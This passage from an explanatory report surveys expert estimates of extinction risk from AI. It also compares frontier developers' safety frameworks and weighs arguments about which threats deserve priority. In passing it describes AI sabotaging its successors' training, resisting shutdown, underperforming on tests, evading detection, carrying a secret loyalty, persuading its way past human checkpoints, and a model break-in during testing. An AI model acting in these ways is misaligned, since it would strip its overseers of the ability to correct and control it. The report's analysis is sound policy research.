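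Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the choice of conferences left out the main ones on AI ethics. Researchers who attend those might well have been more concerned about present harms, though it is harder to guess what probability they would have given to extinction.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote that its results were "coming soon".

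### How a 5% risk can be almost nobody's chief worry

The median of 5% and the UCL survey, in which only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, can both be true even if every researcher has exactly the same beliefs.

Suppose 100 researchers all agree on the invented estimates below for the next fifty years.

| Threat | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
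| Fake videos decide a national election | 90% | None | None |
| An AI-assisted biological attack | 10% | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Human extinction | 5% | 8 billion | 400 million |

Suppose 100 researchers answer two surveys. In the first, they all give extinction a probability of 5%. In the second, they name the one thing that worries them most. Ninety-seven take this to mean the problem they most expect to see, and name fake videos. The other three multiply the probability of each problem by the number of deaths it would cause, and name extinction. The median probability of extinction in the first survey is 5%, and 3% of researchers put extinction first in the second, although nobody has changed their mind.

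If all 100 had multiplied, the second survey would have reported 100% for extinction, even though their estimates were the same. If the 97 had instead considered extinction impossible, the second survey would still have reported 3%, but the median in the first survey would have fallen to zero.

The example shows that the results are compatible, but it doesn't show that they differ for this reason. The real surveys reached different samples, in autumn 2023 and summer 2024, and the second sample may have thought extinction less likely. To find out, a survey would have to ask the same people both questions.

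The example also doesn't show that the three who multiplied probability by deaths were right to put extinction first, because their figure of 400 million expected deaths depends on a guessed 5% chance. If the true chance were one in a million, the expected deaths would be 8,000, far fewer than from the biological attack.

### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how far they agreed with nine statements. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so roughly a fifth or more must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, because a person can think the public alarm is excessive and still want engineers to take precautions.

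Respondents tended to fall into two groups. The first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. They generally wanted more capable AI sooner. The second group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

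Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21% of his respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (In his abstract, he writes that only 21% "had heard of" it, which the detailed results do not support.) Familiarity was associated with greater concern. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

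These links are real but weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read about the subject, rather than the reverse. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from one fellowship programme where they would have learned the vocabulary. 51% of all respondents agreed that a drive for self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many accepted something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

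Field also tested whether reading a short passage would change participants' opinions. He gave each person one of four, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction. None of them changed opinions much. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so it could have missed a small effect, and people can learn only so much from a few minutes' reading. But the result gives little support to the hope that explaining the terms would produce agreement.

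Some of the experts rejected the kind of AI takeover shown in films. When Field asked for the leading misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that AI "will develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Either expert could give a very low p(doom) and still take concentration of power or misuse seriously.

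### People who already worry

Specialists in AI safety give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. That median is five times the median in the 2023 survey of AI authors, even though the summit's question covered a shorter period.

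The respondents know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but they also chose their careers because those arguments had convinced them. The organisers acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards people who already believed the risks deserve attention. Even within this group, individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Surveying certain groups can raise the figure further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave a median answer between 40% and 60% beforehand, to a slightly reworded question from the AI Impacts survey. Self-selection probably explains much of the tenfold difference between the two results, though the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. In another group, which Epoch AI's *How well did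 forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* loosely describes as junior AI professionals, three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In the 2023 survey, 38% of AI authors gave them at least 10%.

The safety leaders' priorities differed from what their p(doom) might suggest. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into each threat than they do now. Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more effort on the threat of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The group leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected very advanced AI to arrive after 2032.

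They may still have thought misaligned AI was at least as great a danger. If 90 people already work on one threat and 10 on another, the next person can be more useful working on the second, even if the first is worse. A critic of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that widely read memos at the event had promoted work on human takeovers. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos.

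For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligent system, both parts of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war, and misuse. The 75 researchers who replied also disagreed about which scenario was most likely, and spread their probability over several.

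A researcher can have a high p(doom) without strongly believing in any one scenario. One who put the total probability of catastrophe at 25% and divided it equally among five scenarios, including a superintelligent takeover, would give each only 5%.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reports a slightly higher count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warn of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down.

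The statement does not call for a slowdown yet, and it gives no probability of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still sign it because they want slowing down to be an option. The signatories' comments vary a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" that people have to coordinate to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll mentions both misuse and misalignment. Laura Weidinger of Google wants assurances that the technology will serve the public interest. Like the safety leaders, the signatories put themselves forward, so the statement shows that concern is widespread at these companies but not what share of their researchers feel it.

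Warnings in September were blunter. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said senior people express more fear in private than in the press.

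Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, and "could" can mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. But others with inside knowledge supported Coxon. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and put the risk of extinction above 10%, agreed with him but called the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, said he shared the fear of AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement.

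Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In October, Irving (2026) wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that he saw "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI.

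Hubinger's estimate is less unusual than the headlines made it seem. In 2023, at least four in ten ordinary AI authors gave a probability of 10% or higher on each of the extinction questions. But he was talking about everyone dying within ten years, whereas their answers covered a century or longer and could include a permanent loss of control that left people alive. The difference in outcome alone can change an answer a great deal. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

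None of these figures comes from a calculation that someone else could repeat. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that underlies current AI, has often put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20% and described this as a gut feeling. The difference between Nanda's 10% and Irving's 50% may therefore reflect temperament as much as evidence. Both researchers know the systems well and neither thinks the chance is negligible, which is more informative than either number.

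The 2023 survey is also too old to show what researchers think now. Its respondents expected AI to take about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. By July 2026, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI could list "frontier math breakthroughs" among AI's achievements in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. Respondents who underestimated the speed of progress by that much might now give catastrophe a higher probability, or at least an earlier date, though fast progress in mathematics does not show whether AI systems will have the goals their developers intended.

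A newer survey suggests that unease has spread since 2023. In that year's AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 27% preferred the current speed, and 38% wanted it faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A month earlier, 64% of Americans in a poll had said that AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

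The 2023 question did not offer stopping as an answer, so the large apparent rise over three years, from about a third to more than half, isn't based on directly comparable results. Wanting a slowdown is also different from expecting a catastrophe. A researcher who gives extinction no chance might want a slowdown to protect jobs, and another who gives it a 10% chance might oppose a slowdown for fear that a less careful country would take the lead.

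## Which threats company safety plans and laws cover

A company that lists a threat in its safety plan has said it will test its models for that threat, and it may have to delay a release. Survey answers, such as a researcher's estimate that extinction has a 10% chance, carry no such commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the plans of twelve developers. One element the plans share is the capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need new safeguards.

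### What three leading developers track

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to invent a new weapon. The third threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this danger first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

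The fourth threshold is automated research, and for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if automation seemed to have doubled the rate of AI progress, with more acceleration likely to follow. If computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain. METR's estimate of a roughly doubled pace at Anthropic comes close to this, but only for well-specified tasks.

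OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" level, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which requires them during development too. One sign of Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company that only doubled its pace of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI also studies whether models underperform on tests, resist shutdown or undermine safeguards, but these "research categories" have no thresholds.

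Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. The April 2026 version added lower warning levels for weapons and misalignment, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes tests for weapons at both the old and new levels. In September, Rijo reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) that Google had tightened security for three types of capability.

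The three developers disagree most about manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, arguing that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. Five months later, Google extended its framework to cover models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation or for cyberattacks.

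### The European and Californian rules

The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, and California has the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets both. It lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its own, separate framework a year earlier. The 2026 plan combines the two sets of rules, so either one alone may name fewer threats. Another developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) has the same four main categories and adds that the company will look for other risks specific to each model.

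The plan for regulators sets a much lower bar for severity than OpenAI's own framework. The plan includes any risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 60 people would meet the plan's definition but not the framework's.

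The table shows what each plan covers and, where there is a threshold, an example of what would trigger action.

| Threat | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | EU and California, as OpenAI applies their rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic training make a weapon | Helps novices make known weapons | Helps prepare or carry out an attack | Helps novices make known weapons |
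| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Helps prepare or carry out an attack | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Loss of control | Could commit sabotage with lasting effects | Studied, without its own threshold | Stealth and awareness of its own situation | Does expert-level work and reliably evades detection |
| Automated AI research | Doubles the rate of progress | Gives every researcher the equivalent of a skilled engineer | Could weaken society's ability to manage AI risks | Part of loss of control |
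| Manipulation | No threshold | Removed in 2025 | Could cause large-scale harm if misused | Listed, with an approach still in development |
| Concentration of power | No threshold | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Jobs | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Every column includes weapons and automated AI research, and also loss of control if OpenAI's research categories count. No column has a threshold for concentration of power or effects on jobs. Of the many harms classed as social disruption, only manipulation is nearly covered, and the plans treat it mainly as misuse.

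This agreement is weaker evidence than four lists written independently would be. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that its criteria for choosing threats were partly based on Meta's framework. If the first companies to write such plans overlooked a threat, lawmakers could easily have overlooked it too.

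### Why concentration of power and jobs are missing

The most convincing explanation is that companies can test a model's abilities before release but not its effects on society. OpenAI tracks a threat only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. Testers can ask a model to troubleshoot the steps for making a virus, but they cannot find out how many people the model will put out of work in three years, because that depends on employers, prices and what rivals release. Permanent rule by a small group would easily count as severe and impossible to undo, so OpenAI probably leaves it off the list because testers cannot measure it.

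Companies track some threats that they find hard to measure. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company revised the threshold again in July and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Google has built tests for manipulation, while OpenAI thinks that monitoring models after release often works better. Companies could also test for parts of the threat from concentration of power, such as whether a model would help plan a coup or has a secret loyalty.

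Companies may also be reluctant to name themselves as the danger. This is a guess, because none of the plans gives it as a reason. Such a threshold would be awkward to enforce anyway, because the people it was meant to restrain would be in charge of it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its safety group.

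Anthropic comes closest to including concentration of power. Its threshold for automated research mentions sudden changes in the global balance of power. Once a developer crosses that threshold, the policy recommends controls that would stop even the chief executive from getting around the rules on how people may use the model. However, this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. Its own plans include logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff, which would make it harder to insert a secret loyalty into a model unnoticed.

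OpenAI's leaders have discussed concentration of power outside the company's formal plans. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), they wrote that competition "helps prevent" it. On this view, rival companies provide the protection, so OpenAI would not need a threshold of its own.

Another reason for lawmakers to leave these threats out is that competition and employment law already deal with dominant companies and dismissed workers. But those laws leave gaps. Employment law, for example, may protect a clerk from unfair dismissal but does little for a graduate whom no company hires. AI rules don't fill this gap, because they are designed for sudden disasters. If AI eliminated 100,000 jobs that each paid $40,000 a year, the workers would lose $4 billion in the first year. That is four times the $1 billion figure in OpenAI's plan for regulators, but the loss would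 come from thousands of separate decisions instead of a single incident, and lost wages are not property damage.

### What a threshold changes

A company can take a threat seriously without giving it a threshold. Anthropic's safety plan has none for cyberattacks, but the company investigated break-ins by its models at length and published its findings. It says its usage policy and its research on AI's social effects address concerns outside the plan. Without a threshold, though, the plan doesn't define in advance what result would require the company to act.

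OpenAI's Astra model shows how much can depend on whether a safety plan covers a threat. On August 7, 2026, the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), all work involving Astra then had to meet the strictest security standard, and much of it stopped until it did. The company also paused one of the main kinds of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. These measures were also a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had confirmed that the model was Critical. The framework would not have required OpenAI to stop if its staff had instead found that Astra would put a million people out of work.

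Thresholds are also less binding than they were. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

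Companies keep changing their plans. Anthropic issued five versions of its plan between February and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework to reflect the abilities of future models and the environments they operate in.

### What the largest companies disclose

Most large companies use AI without developing advanced models, and they have no thresholds of this kind. To find out which risks such companies mention at all, the team behind the Queensland survey studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900 (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Unmitigated?*, 2026). They searched 539 public documents for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks that their expert panel had rated. A language model sorted the passages, and people checked its results.

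About a third of the 100 largest companies (32%) acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% | 3.9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
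| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0.0% |

Companies were no more likely to mention the risks that experts considered most severe. The correlation between mentions and severity was −0.16, with an uncertainty range from −0.54 to 0.28, so there may be no relationship. Companies tend to report what could hurt their own business, which makes this result less alarming. Hackers can rob a bank, and a rejected applicant can sue an employer for discrimination, but a food manufacturer can do little about the abilities of someone else's model.

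That excuse does not apply to the 13 companies among the largest 100 that develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and only two acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out several leading developers that are not publicly traded, so it provides little evidence about the companies with the most detailed safety plans.

None of the 200 companies mentioned power centralization, and self-interest alone does not explain why. Most of them buy AI from others and would have reason to complain, since they could suffer if a few suppliers became too powerful. They may not have thought about it, or they may describe it as dependence on a supplier, which the researchers might not have counted. The low figure for jobs may also be misleading, because a quarter of the largest companies acknowledged the "devaluation of human creativity", a category that includes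 disruption to industries built on creative and knowledge work.

Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it and do nothing. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some kind of safeguard, but rarely in enough detail to show which risk it addressed. The researchers want companies to report on a standard list of AI risks, as many already do on climate. They cite evidence that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after reporting became compulsory. However, no company could measure its contribution to concentration of power as easily as it can count its own tonnes of carbon.

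## Arguments over which threat deserves most attention

Safety plans mostly cover threats that developers can test for before they release a model. This is practical, but a threat isn't less important just because nobody can test for it. People who argue about priorities usually point instead to how many people a threat could kill, whether it is already doing harm, how fast AI spreads, or who gains from warnings about it.

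### Extinction and expected harm

The case for putting extinction first multiplies the damage by the chance that it happens. It has three premises:

1. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, far more than any other harm from AI.
2. The chance of it is not negligible.
3. Work done now can noticeably reduce that chance.

The third premise is easy to overlook. Suppose a government has $100 million to spend. A health programme would save one life for every $5,000, or 20,000 lives in all. Research on controlling AI would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction, however large that risk is. If the risk is 5%, the research lowers it to 4.95%, which saves 4 million lives on average (0.0005 × 8 billion people).

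| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved by the research | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | Research |
| 5% | 4 million | Research |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | Research |
| 1 in 4,000 | 20,000 | Equal |
| 1 in a million | 80 | Health programme |

The median answer of 5% in the AI Impacts survey is 200 times the break-even point, while someone who puts the risk at one in a million should fund the health programme. The result is just as sensitive to the third premise. If the research removed only one part in 100,000 of the risk, it would save 4,000 lives even if the risk were 5%, fewer than the health programme would. Nobody has measured the risk or how much of it the research would remove. Counting future generations strengthens the case for the research. With a hundred future people for everyone alive today, the break-even point in the table falls to about one in 400,000.

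In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) defends a more modest principle, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He cites the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk of about 1 in 10 million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. He concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger needs an exceptionally good case, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm.

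In the example above, a risk of one in 10 million would make the research worth eight lives. A threat can therefore be serious enough to need watching by Price's standard and still rank low for funding. Price wants researchers to work on near and distant risks together, and does not ask them to put extinction first.

The standard objection to ranking threats by multiplying their size by their probability is Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back an enormous fortune tomorrow. If he promises enough, multiplying the fortune by the tiny probability that he is telling the truth favors handing over the wallet. By the same method, anyone could win an argument about priorities by inventing a bigger disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That reply is fair as long as the experts' figures are meaningful, which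 is doubtful because they are partly gut feeling.

Another objection is that people can deal with the problem when it comes closer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a series of checkpoints. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the economy and perhaps give it access to weapons. They could stop at any checkpoint. Until the economy was fully automated, the AI would also depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive.

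Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could probably persuade or bargain its way past them. The early checkpoints look more likely to work, and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was an attempt to use one. But if only the early checkpoints work, the objection becomes a reason to act soon.

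### Harms that are already happening

Many critics would prioritise the damage AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the view of Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who wants to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased results and the loss of privacy. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise urge policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

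The argument for prioritizing present harms has two main premises. The first is that these harms are certain and fall on identifiable people, such as an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. The second is that people can check whether a remedy works. An auditor can compare the system's rejections before and after a fix, but nobody can tell whether a piece of safety research prevented an extinction or whether none would have happened without it.

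Some critics also argue from fairness. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to wealthy people in rich countries treating extinction as the most important risk while poorer countries bear harms that are already possible. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which began before today's language models. The paper does not dismiss existential risk, but it asks whose livelihood is at stake when people rank that risk first.

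Ranking threats by certainty leaves little room for prevention. A city that spent money only on harms already under way would house flood victims but never inspect its dams. The people a dam failure would kill are just as real as the flood victims, even though no one can identify them yet.

A defender of prioritizing present harms can reply that responsibility matters as well as the number of people affected. A company that sold a biased hiring system owes the rejected applicants a remedy, regardless of any future threat to humanity. This argument is convincing about the company's duties, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide a research budget, because the government did not cause most of these harms and must also protect people from future ones.

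Work on current harms and work on existential risk overlap more than either side suggests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that short-term harms from existing AI may magnify other existential risks. For example, misinformation that made people refuse a vaccine would make an engineered virus deadlier. Not all work serves both aims, though. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing bias from training data might not reduce the risk from a superintelligent system.

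Swoboda and colleagues also examine a bolder claim, that nobody needs to study machine takeover. On this view, AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and belief in hype, and people already have good reasons to correct those. They answer that people may have to study takeover to find out which failings matter most. They also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough to make other precautions unnecessary.

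### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a new species that might take over. Their essay of April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares it to electricity and the internet. "Normal" does not mean minor, since they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

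1. A new AI method affects the world only after people have turned it into products and adopted them.
2. Adoption is slow where mistakes are costly, because of safety rules, old habits and the need to test things in real conditions.
3. Society therefore has time to adapt, and people can keep control of AI as a tool.

If AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, accidents, misuse and familiar problems such as inequality deserve more attention than takeover. They also think drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if they are right about AI.

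In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay looks at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. The essay had pointed to a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt AI tools. More importantly, the AI Futures Project expects the decisive adoption to happen inside AI companies, which face few rules and know how to use their own models.

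Events in 2026 support the essay's view that AI affects employment slowly. The journalist Thompson (2026) discusses the essay's thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that he agrees with them on this point. Unemployment was below 5%, and even occupations that had seemed vulnerable were growing. In September, Narayanan wrote that AI now generates nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need software engineers and deliver products only moderately faster.

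AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effects on the economy. Axios reported in September that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". These reports are consistent with the essay's claim that impact would be slow however fast AI methods improved.

The break-in at Hugging Face does not fit easily with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, because it happened during testing, before any customer had adopted the system. But ordinary monitoring would have caught it sooner, which fits the view that people can control AI without a technical breakthrough.

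Slow adoption of AI does not protect against misuse. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can skip the slow process of changing an organisation. Their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do.

In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He expects people to remain necessary because some of the work between tasks is hard to specify. But he wrote in September that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could upset the balance of control. He considers regulating such a loop more important than regulating the computing power used in training.

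Much of the disagreement depends on how likely an intelligence explosion is. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two estimates of the chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil says around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says more than 50%. Both think society needs a plan either way.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and put no probabilities on the alternatives. Someone who agreed with Erdil could accept their median and still be alarmed by a 20% chance of something far more abrupt. Their essay is good evidence about what to expect, but a poor guide to how much to spend on unlikely outcomes.

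### Whose interests extinction warnings serve

Some critics think the companies themselves gain from talk of extinction. Their case has three premises:

1. A company that calls its product potentially world-ending also advertises how powerful it is, which attracts investors.
2. If the main danger comes from future systems, the people building those systems look like the natural experts and can shape the rules.
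3. Rules that demand licences and expensive tests hurt small rivals more than large companies.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price criticises, makes the first point and compares the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. O'Sullivan (2025) develops the second in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writing that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. The third follows from the relative burden of a fixed fee. If a licence costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $40 million pays half.

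Governments can use the same grand language to justify an AI race. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) describes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it, wins. Sinha thinks panic about rogue machines and hype about miraculous ones both mislead the public.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that warnings cause investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that companies in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco, usually play risks down. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's agreements stopped staff from alerting regulators to dangers. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI profits from alarm, though a company could welcome talk of distant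 superintelligence and still want to hide a fault in this year's product. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this side of the debate also has interests at stake.

The resignations and calls for restraint of 2026 are better evidence against the claim that the warnings are just marketing, because they came with statements that few investors would find attractive. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he said that neither his employer nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

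A company can act against its employees' sincere beliefs. Responding to the warnings, New York state legislator Alex Bores said that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. This supports the charge of hypocrisy but weakens the premise that AI companies want expensive rules to keep out rivals, because a company with that aim would have welcomed the audits.

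A company's motives also don't establish whether a danger is real. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Motives matter most when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as how close it is to automating its own research. They give outsiders good reason to demand evidence from companies, but don't justify ignoring researchers elsewhere who have nothing to sell.

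### The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Several of these critics believe that focusing on extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now. The best test of this so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

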